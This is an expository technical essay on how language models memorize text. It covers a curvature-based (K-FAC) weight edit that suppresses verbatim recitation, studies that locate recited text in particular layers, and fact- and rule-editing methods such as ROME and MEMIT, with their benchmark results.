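Training moves the weights until small steps no longer lower the loss by much. The slope is then close to zero in every direction, but the loss still rises faster in some directions than in others when the weights move away. If they move a small distance $\delta$ along some direction, the loss rises by about

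$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12\,h\,\delta^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if $h$ is 100, but by only 0.005 if $h$ is 1. Researchers call directions with high curvature sharp and those with low curvature flat.

Merullo and colleagues deleted the flattest directions in a model's weights, and the model stopped reciting most of the memorized text. Earlier work had linked memorization to sharpness. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, proposed the curvature around a training image as a measure of how far a network has memorized it, though this curvature concerns changes to the image rather than to the weights. A memorized answer depends on an exact match, so a small change can spoil it, which might suggest deleting the sharpest directions instead.

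The explanation is that they measured curvature averaged over many examples. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and all of them use one direction that serves a rule, with a curvature of 1 for each. A hundred of them are also memorized, each through a direction of its own that has a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the others. The average curvature along a direction $d$ is

$$\bar h(d)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}h_n(d).$$

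The average curvature is 1 for the rule's direction and 100/10,000 = 0.01 for each memorized example's direction. A memorized example's direction is thus a hundred times flatter than the rule's on average, although it is a hundred times sharper for that one example.

Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples largely cancel out in the average. The curvatures they average are never negative, so "dilute" would be more accurate than "cancel out". In image generators, curvature can also describe a whole model without describing single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature shows when in training a model starts to memorize, but not how often it copies a particular image.

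Average curvature thus depends on both how many examples use a direction and how sharply each one depends on it. A fact that appears in a hundred thousand documents could look like shared structure, and a rarely used rule could have curvature as low as that of an obscure memorized fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Finding and deleting the flat directions

Calculating every curvature directly is impractical. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the full table of their curvatures has a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, an approximation that James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015. It replaces this table with two tables of a million entries each.

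K-FAC relies on a fact about how gradients arise. For one token, let $a$ be the list of activations that enter the matrix, and $g$ the list of rates at which the loss would change if each output of the matrix moved. The slope for any single weight is one entry of $g$ times one entry of $a$. Now take a component of the matrix that responds to a pattern $v$ in the input and adds a pattern $u$ to the output. Its average curvature is the average of $(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2$. K-FAC treats the two factors as unrelated and multiplies their separate averages:

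$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2(v\cdot a)^2\big]\approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big].$$

The edit then takes four steps.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text and record $a$ and $g$. To compute $g$, draw each next token from the model's own predictions, which makes the average squared slope equal to the curvature.
2. Form the tables $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$ and find their eigenvectors. Those of $A$ are input patterns $v_j$, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ gives the average strength of each. Those of $G$ are output patterns $u_i$, and $\lambda_i$ gives how strongly the loss depends on each.
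3. Write the weight matrix as a sum of components, $W=\sum_{ij}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$, and give each component the score $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the components with the highest scores until they make up a chosen share of the total score, and delete the rest.

Suppose a matrix has two input and two output patterns, the two values of $\mu$ are 9 and 1, and the two values of $\lambda$ are 4 and 0.1. The four scores are 36, 4, 0.9 and 0.1, which total 41. The first component makes up 88% of the total, so an experimenter who wanted to keep at least 60% would delete the other three. A component can score low because its input pattern is rare or because the loss hardly depends on its output.

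Merullo and colleagues applied this to the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training text is public. In layers 23 to 25 of 32, they edited only the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and kept 60% of the total score. They used about 500 memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to keep, but they computed the scores and made the deletions without any information about which text was memorized.

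Even before the edit, the flattest half of the directions in layer 22 responded about 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. These are differences of degree, since both groups responded to both kinds of text.

### Recitation after the edit

The researchers tested recitation on about 500 more passages from the training text and on 512 historical quotations that they had not used in choosing the settings. The model had to continue each training passage correctly for 48 tokens and each quotation for 8. They compared the K-FAC edit with two others, BalancedSubnet and a singular-value edit. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) introduced BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a forget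 set and stays low on a retain set. The singular-value edit deletes the weakest components of the weight matrix itself and needs no text.

| | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 19 corresponds to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. All three edits therefore harmed general prediction somewhat. BalancedSubnet worked well on passages like those in its forget set but much less well on quotations. When it blocked recitation, the model often produced nonsense such as "measure measure measure", whereas after the K-FAC edit the model usually produced a coherent alternative.

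The singular-value edit did about as well as K-FAC in this model, which is a problem for the argument about curvature because deleting weak components may be enough. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods partly pick out the same directions, because a weight matrix may respond most strongly to the most common input patterns, but they didn't test this directly. K-FAC did better on quotations in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which still recited 27.7% of them, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

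Exact recitation is also easy to break. If a model gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 38% of 48-token passages without a mistake. Merullo and colleagues therefore also counted near matches, in which at least three quarters of the text was right. After the K-FAC edit, the model produced near matches for only 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotations, so an occasional wrong word can't explain the failures. But a single early mistake changes the context for every later token, so some large departures from the text may have started with a small error.

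After the edit, the model still reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens from the passages, and 13.3 when the researchers varied where the prompt started and ended. They don't claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect that further training could bring memorized text back.

### The same edit on planted labels

When a language model stops reciting a passage, there's no correct answer to replace it, but an image classifier that stops repeating a wrong label can give the true one. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images, then applied the K-FAC edit to its first and last layers. The share of mislabelled images that the network gave their random labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share it gave their true labels rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, although the training data didn't include those true labels.

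Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A network of the same design trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered nearly half the lost accuracy. The singular-value edit removed the random labels equally well but recovered fewer true labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. Here, curvature did help separate the planted labels from the rule. The sharp and flat directions also differed more in networks trained with more weight decay, which is consistent with evidence that weight decay makes a network rely more on shared structure.

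### From recited text to logic

The researchers then tested the edited language model on other tasks, including closed-book questions, which require the model to recall a fact from its weights, and open-book questions, where the prompt contains the relevant text.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Recitation | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Closed-book facts | 74–86% |
| Open-book answers | 93–99% |
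| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. In one logic task, the model tracks seven objects as people swap them. Guessing would score about 14%, and the model scored 15.2% before the edit and 16.8% after, so its stable score means little. True-or-false logic expressions are better evidence, since accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

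The order in the table, which gives accuracy in percent, might only reflect how fragile each ability is. BalancedSubnet is a partial check on this, because it raised perplexity by a similar amount.

| | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
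| Multi-step sums | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |

The K-FAC edit did more harm than BalancedSubnet to trivia answers from memory, while BalancedSubnet did more harm when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. BalancedSubnet also left multi-step sums almost intact but badly hurt the model's judgement of adjective order. Facts and sums therefore do not always fail first when a model is damaged, and the directions that K-FAC removed must have mattered to them in particular. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test with random damage would be, because BalancedSubnet's training explicitly protects ordinary text, and an encyclopedia article in the prompt may resemble the memorized text that it learned to block.

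Among facts, the loss depended heavily on the kind of fact. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Accuracy on those two hardly changed, but accuracy on which person runs a company fell by 78% relative to the original model. They ordered the relations roughly by how often the training text mentions the two items together, using estimates from an older model with different training data, and the rarest relations lost the most. (Companies also change their chief executives, so the training text may have given conflicting answers.)

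Frequency explains this better than arbitrariness does. Who sings in a band can't be worked out from facts about other bands, yet the model kept those facts. If many documents mention a fact, many examples use the directions that carry it, which raises the average curvature of those directions. The edit thus seems to separate widely used from rarely used knowledge, a distinction that overlaps with the one between rules and arbitrary facts but isn't the same.

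*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) use K-FAC to confine changes to flat directions, where they should have little effect on what the model is meant to keep. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic and recall of rare facts can still depend on these directions. If the sample used to measure curvature contains few examples of either, a change could damage them and barely affect the average loss.

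The K-FAC edit also does not let anyone choose which memorized text to remove. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which builds on related ideas, acknowledges that the kind of editing it studies cannot delete information selectively enough for unlearning.

### Why arithmetic breaks

After the edit, addition held up slightly worse than closed-book factual recall. Under a simple division between rules and facts, it should have survived as well as logic did, because addition follows a rule. The edit seems to have hurt calculation more than the reasoning around it. In one word problem, the edited model used the same steps as the original model and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on a set of advanced mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer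 science questions from the same collection stayed at about 26%.

Part of the gap between arithmetic and other tasks may come from how strict the tasks are. A problem that takes four calculations comes out right only 66% of the time if each calculation is right 90% of the time. But BalancedSubnet's score on the same word problems fell much less, so strictness can't be the whole explanation.

The model may have memorized many sums. Goodfire compares this to the multiplication tables people learn by heart. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and storing the sum of each pair separately would take about 61,000 bits, or about 30,000 parameters at 2 bits each. A model with 7 billion parameters has ample room for that, but it can't have memorized every longer sum.

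*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) argues for an intermediate explanation, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow patterns that work together. One heuristic might respond to sums within a certain range, like the unit for sums between 7,000 and 9,000 in the small transformer that Du and colleagues studied. Each heuristic is a kind of rule because it covers more than one sum, but few examples use it, so its average curvature would be low and the K-FAC edit would tend to remove it.

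Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue instead, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), that models represent numbers with repeating, wave-like patterns and add by combining them, much as small networks trained on clock-face addition do. This would be a general procedure that doesn't need a separate pattern for each range of numbers. It could still lie in flat directions if ordinary text rarely requires it, and it could be easy to disrupt if it depends on precise weights.

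Merullo and colleagues accept that their results fit both accounts. Both could be partly right if a model represents numbers as waves and uses narrow heuristics to choose the answer. Researchers could measure curvature again on text full of sums. If arithmetic looked flat only because sums were rare in the original sample, an edit based on the new measurements should spare more of it. Researchers could also check which sums fail, because losing a few heuristics should mostly affect certain ranges of numbers.

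An ability that breaks under this edit doesn't necessarily rely on memorized answers, because a narrow or rarely used rule can also depend on flat directions.

### Which layers recite

Studies that looked for recitation in particular layers have disagreed as much as studies of planted labels. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers. It compared 442 passages that the model recites for 50 tokens with passages the model doesn't recite. The gradients for recited passages were more concentrated in the lower layers. One attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer) in a low layer stood out, and it drew mostly on rare words.

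Stoehr and colleagues then trained the model to stop reciting, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Compared with changing all the weights, this removed more of the recitation and disturbed other passages less. Changing a random 0.1% didn't work. The high-gradient weights therefore had a special effect on recitation, though that alone doesn't show that they contained the text.

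Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, instead found that the upper layers mattered most for recitation. They switched off attention in one layer at a time, so that each token could draw only on itself in that layer. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers of a larger GPT-Neo model greatly reduced recitation and had little effect on standard benchmarks. Doing it in the earliest layers usually made the model incoherent. Recitation fell less in larger models.

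Their own mathematical analysis suggests that recitation may appear to be located in the upper layers partly because it is a stricter test than multiple choice. A disturbance in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, while one near the end has less chance to spread. A late change may therefore be large enough to break an exact recitation but too small to change the answer to a multiple-choice question.

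In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier suggest that the two groups mostly studied different kinds of recited text. A model can recite some passages mainly by guessing because they are largely predictable from the prompt, such as code that repeats a template, but it has to recall others. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to use a language model's attention patterns to classify passages as guessed, recalled or unmemorized, then checked which of the model's layers those networks relied on.

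For guessed passages, the lower layers mattered most, especially links between the prompt and similar text in the continuation. For recalled passages, the final layers mattered most, and each token there drew on the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' set were code, which would explain why the lower layers stood out in that set. This plausibly reconciles the results, but the evidence is indirect because Dentan and colleagues studied only attention, only in the Pythia family of models, and didn't remove anything to confirm that those layers were necessary.

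In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report that the activity of individual units also differs most between memorized and computed answers in the deeper layers. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add four numbers, but to output a fixed random code whenever the last two numbers were one of ten chosen pairs. They then looked for cases where swapping the first two numbers, which doesn't affect the sum, switched the model from the memorized code to the right sum or back. Some units had very different activity when the model gave the code than when it gave the sum. When they shifted the activity of these units, the model changed from the memorized code to the right sum in 70% of cases, and the reverse in 68%.

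This is good evidence that those units influence which of the two answers the model gives, but weaker evidence about where the model stores the codes. A model's deeper layers are already preparing its output, so their activity should differ when the outputs differ.

The location also varies between model families. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families, removing attention heads one at a time to find those that mattered most for recitation. Models in the same family had similar distributions of important heads across layers, whatever their size, but the distributions differed between families. In the largest Pythia model, the most important heads for two passages of the same kind of text overlapped by 68% on average. For passages of different kinds, the overlap was 15%, compared with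 11% for heads chosen at random. Few heads mattered for nearly all kinds of text, about 1.4% in one large model and none in some others.

Language models do not all store recited text in the same layer or set of heads. Flat directions may be a more consistent sign of recited text than location is, as Goodfire argues, but the evidence for this comes from fewer models.

### How much of a recited passage is memorized

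A model can recite a passage without storing every word of it, because it can predict some of the words from its general knowledge of language. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two versions of each, which differed only in whether new passages appeared repeatedly among the ordinary text. The version trained without the new passages correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other version recited.

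They also found that models further along in training memorized longer stretches of the new passages, and that passages with their tokens shuffled were usually harder to memorize. Both results fit the capacity argument. A better language model can already predict more of an ordinary passage, so it has less to store, and shuffling leaves few patterns that the model can use for prediction.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal activity at one layer from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that hadn't. This could make the second model produce the next memorized token, but almost never the next four, so no single layer's activity contained the whole passage. In most layers where copying worked, the second model's own weights could do that layer's processing in more than half of the successful cases, despite never having been trained on the passage. In a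 few low layers, they could do so in only about 30% of cases. Those layers probably hold more of what is specific to the passages, but even there memorization is far from fully separate from general processing.

Jing Huang and colleagues also tested changing only the weights with the largest gradients. Afterward, GPT-Neo 125M still recited 23 of 50 tokens on average when given the original prompt. When they tried about a thousand altered prompts per passage, with different starting or ending points or a word replaced, the longest match averaged 36 tokens. Taking the best of a thousand attempts is bound to raise the figure somewhat, but the model could often still recite a passage that it no longer recited from the original prompt. The passage therefore can't have been stored only in the weights that the method changed.

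## Editing a fact and editing a rule

If a language model stores arbitrary facts and rules differently, the facts should be easier to edit. An editor should be able to change a stranger's birthday without changing anything else. But most facts that people want to update affect other facts. When a footballer joins a club in Miami, the player's league and country of residence have to change too, so editing only the club should leave the model contradicting itself. A rule should be hard to change by editing a single case, because the other cases still support it.

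### How a model looks up a fact

The feed-forward block in each layer of a transformer has two weight matrices. If $h$ is the list of activations that enters the block for one token, the block computes

$$k=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h),\qquad v=Wk,$$

where $\sigma$ is the units' response curve. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this works like a memory. The first matrix turns the token into a key, $k$, and the second returns a value, $v$, which the layer adds to the token's activations. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key would stand for the tower, and the value would include its location in Seattle.

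In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for this lookup using a method they call causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model.

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, so that it will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
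3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations at the last token of the name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks in the middle layers brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

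### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts in one of these blocks with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the tower's key, $k_*$, by averaging $k$ over 50 short texts that end with its name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, $v_*$, that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the second matrix so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$ and other keys return nearly the same values as before:

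$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which patterns are common in the keys of ordinary text, here Wikipedia. The edit can change every weight in $W$, but it is a single direction in weight space. For any other key $k$, the share of the change that spills over is

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Suppose each key has two components and each value is one number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. The first component is common in ordinary text and the second is rare, so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1) and another Seattle landmark's is (1, 0). With weights (2, 1), the Space Needle's value is 3 and the other landmark's is 2, so the model places both in Seattle. To lower the Space Needle's value to −3, ROME changes the weights to (1.4, −4.4). The other landmark's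 value falls by only a tenth as much, to 1.4, so the model still places that landmark in Seattle. An edit that ignored $C$ would change the weights to (−1, −2) and move both landmarks to Paris.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more likely than the true one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more likely in 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the chosen fact just as reliably but reduced the share for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME therefore came close to changing only the chosen fact, but it works in only one direction. Changing the answer about the Space Needle doesn't change the answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs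 a second edit.

### Ten thousand facts and a stricter test

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, doesn't force each new key to return exactly the right value. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together, which gives the update

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(C_0+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

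The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ holds the gap between each desired value and the current one, and $C_0$ is a scaled version of $C$ that sets how strongly to protect the old associations. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first supplies a sixth of the needed change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.

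After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the true one for 98.9% of edited prompts and 88.6% of reworded ones. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, all three figures were about 50%, no better than chance. They note that MEMIT doesn't cover mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge, so its success is evidence only about editing facts.

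MEMIT (2022) is still a standard point of comparison. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it. But the early success rates came from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, point out that testers often did two things that are impossible in real use. They fed the model the correct answer token by token while it was answering, and they cut off its output at the length of the correct answer.

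Yang and colleagues used six editing methods to correct the model Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had got wrong, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. They let the model answer freely and had another language model grade the answers. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in tests of the older kind. ROME's rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. The rates for GRACE and WISE, two newer methods that add memory to the model instead of changing its existing weights, fell to 1.2% and 21.6%, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. A local edit can therefore change an isolated fact, but much less reliably than the first results suggested.

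### Tracing doesn't show where to edit

Causal tracing suggested that the model stored its facts in the middle layers, and successful edits there seemed to confirm this. Meng and colleagues also found that, averaged over many facts, edits generalized best at about the same layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing locates it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to be in layers that ROME and MEMIT don't usually edit, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, when it should have been positive if tracing showed where to edit. In most other layers it was close to zero.

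Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. There was little variation left for tracing to explain, because ROME reached at least 96% of the largest possible improvement in every layer except the last. But the result was much the same for other editing methods and tasks whose success varied more, so this can't be the full explanation. One of these tasks, erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely, is close to unlearning. Even in the task designed to resemble tracing most closely, where the model had to give the right answer despite a noisy subject name, adding the tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

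Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that comes from others. Each layer adds its output to a running total. If several layers together push the total 3 units towards "Seattle", an edited layer that pushes it 6 units towards "Paris" will win, whether or not it had anything to do with the original fact. (Real layers also respond to each other's outputs, so the sum isn't quite this simple.)

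This removes one of the two supports for the claim that facts are stored in the middle layers. Tracing is still evidence about which activations carry a fact while the model answers. But a successful edit shows only that the model can use a new association written at that point. The old association may remain elsewhere. The success of a rank-one edit also doesn't show that training stored the original fact in a single direction, because the editor chose the form of the change. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship between tracing results and edit success could be different in larger models.

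### Consequences that don't follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and answer questions that combine the edit with another fact, such as "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" The edit should also hold when a question uses Prince's full name. Other questions check that the edit doesn't change facts it shouldn't, including who Prince's mother and real sister are. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed.

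The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of edits. The edited models had little trouble when the subject's name was changed, but they often failed on the logical consequences of an edit. For ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% after edits to randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% after edits to popular ones. This fits the prediction about connected facts, since far more facts depend on a popular subject. A model has also seen facts about popular subjects more often, so the old answers may simply be harder to override.

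Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The models could then often work out its consequences. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain most of ROME's failures on that model.

After ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of 200 failures, so most failures weren't the predicted kind, in which the old facts survive and contradict the new one. In 45% the model avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. ROME also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, it preserved only 37.6% of the other facts that Cohen and colleagues tested about the edited subject, such as who Prince's mother is.

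The design of ROME suggests why editing one fact about a subject can damage others. The key represents the Space Needle rather than its location, so the edited layer returns the new value whenever the name comes up, whatever the question is. The only protection is a requirement that the model continue "Space Needle is a" as before. Different subjects have different keys, which explains how ROME can spare other landmarks and still damage what the model knows about this one. Even logically unrelated facts are exposed. A person's birthday implies nothing about their employer, but editing the birthday could change the model's answers about the employer because both facts depend on the same key.

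One remedy is to edit the consequences too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues) uses logical rules taken from databases to generate the linked facts, then edits the whole group, and reports an improvement of more than 30% in logical generalization. This makes the answers more consistent, but an outside program has to work out what follows from the edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tests don't measure such consequences and proposes one that does.

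### Edits that arrive one after another

Real updates arrive over months or years, and small side effects can add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested GPT-J over a long series of single edits. With both ROME and MEMIT, each new edit increasingly affected other facts and earlier edits, until the model suddenly broke down. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. In Yang and colleagues' more realistic test, the average success rate was about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

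Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain much of the breakdown by how far the weights move. Suppose that a single edit can move a matrix by at most one unit. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, as with MEMIT, 10,000 edits can move it by 10,000 units. Methods such as AlphaEdit protect earlier edits as well as old knowledge, so each new edit has less room. The limit on the $t$-th edit shrinks roughly as $1/t$, and the total after 10,000 edits is at most about

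$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10{,}000}\approx 10.$$

After each edit, Liu and colleagues' method sets the weights to what they would be if MEMIT had made all the edits so far in one batch, starting from the original model. This puts a fixed limit on how far the weights move in total, however many edits there are. The limit is a worst-case bound and assumes that the keys and the required changes stay moderate in size. That assumption fails as a model nears collapse.

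In one paper's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single edits. With the paper's own method, Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, still gave the new answer for 91.3% of CounterFact edits after 10,000 edits, compared with 98.8% after the first 1,000. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the edited model gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded prompts, and it scored 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000 on keeping its original answers to unrelated prompts. A stable score on general tests is therefore weak evidence that the edits left other facts unchanged.

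Other recent work also tries to keep many edits from interfering with each other. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits distort the strongest components of the weight matrices, which the model needs for its general abilities. Its method removes the part of each edit that would distort them. This agrees with evidence from recitation that widely used knowledge and one-off items depend on partly different directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that several methods that still work after a long series of edits share a normalization step. This step makes successive changes nearly perpendicular, and performance collapses immediately without it.

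*HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts. In its examples, the edited model still answers correctly after 20,000 edits, while competing methods often produce nonsense or lose early edits. The best layer may therefore differ from fact to fact, even though causal tracing doesn't find it. Progress also depends on what is being edited. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes an editor designed for several facts about the same subject, whose overall score on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

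### Changing a formula

Few experiments so far have edited rules. One reason to edit them, Zhou, Ren and colleagues argue in *RuleEdit*, is that changing a rule once should do less damage than changing every case it covers.

The most direct comparison with fact editing comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote a false version of each. For example, the geometric mean of two numbers became the square root of their sum instead of their product. They expressed each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked example (under the false rule, the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 5, not 12).

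The following table shows how often edits worked in 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. The fact results are from Yang and colleagues, and the rule results are from Wang and colleagues. Both groups let the model answer freely and used another language model to grade the answers, but their graders and prompts differed.

| | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact facts | 87.7% | 49.1% |
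| ROME, real question-answering facts | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| ROME, rules | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact facts | 88.2% | 55.7% |
| MEMIT, real question-answering facts | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| MEMIT, rules | 53.5% | 37.8% |

Editing rules worked somewhat less well than editing facts. The other three models in Wang and colleagues' study gave the new answer to the edited prompt in 80% to 98% of cases, so they could usually learn the new formula or example as a statement. But they rarely applied the change consistently across formula, description and example, scoring between 11% and 20% on this measure after a MEMIT edit.

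Causal tracing suggested that this was because worked examples depend on later layers than formulas and descriptions do. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4 and worked examples on layers 13 to 15, and the other models showed a similar gap. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote formulas and descriptions into early layers and worked examples into middle ones. The next table gives their results for Qwen2-7B, including a version of the method that wrote all three forms into one fixed range of layers.

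| | Edited prompt | Numerical examples | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.3% | 38.9% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | 97.8% | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All forms, one range of layers | 97.2% | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All forms, two ranges of layers | 98.2% | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from teaching the model all three forms, not from choosing separate layers for them. ROME and MEMIT had received one form at a time, so their low scores don't show that editing a few neighbouring layers can't change a rule. Separate layers helped more with numerical examples, by 14 points in this model and about 6 in Llama 3. Editing more layers caused no extra side effects by Wang and colleagues' measure. Unrelated answers stayed the same in 52.1% of cases, compared with 46.3% for MEMIT and 50.1% for ROME.

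These "rules" are also more like facts than the rule for the English past tense is. The formula for the geometric mean is the definition of a named term, and a model can lose it and still be able to multiply and take square roots. When an edited model fails to apply the new formula to examples, the failure looks much like failing to answer related questions correctly after an edit that gives someone a new sibling. A harder test would change how a model adds or forms regular past tenses, and then check cases not included in the edit.

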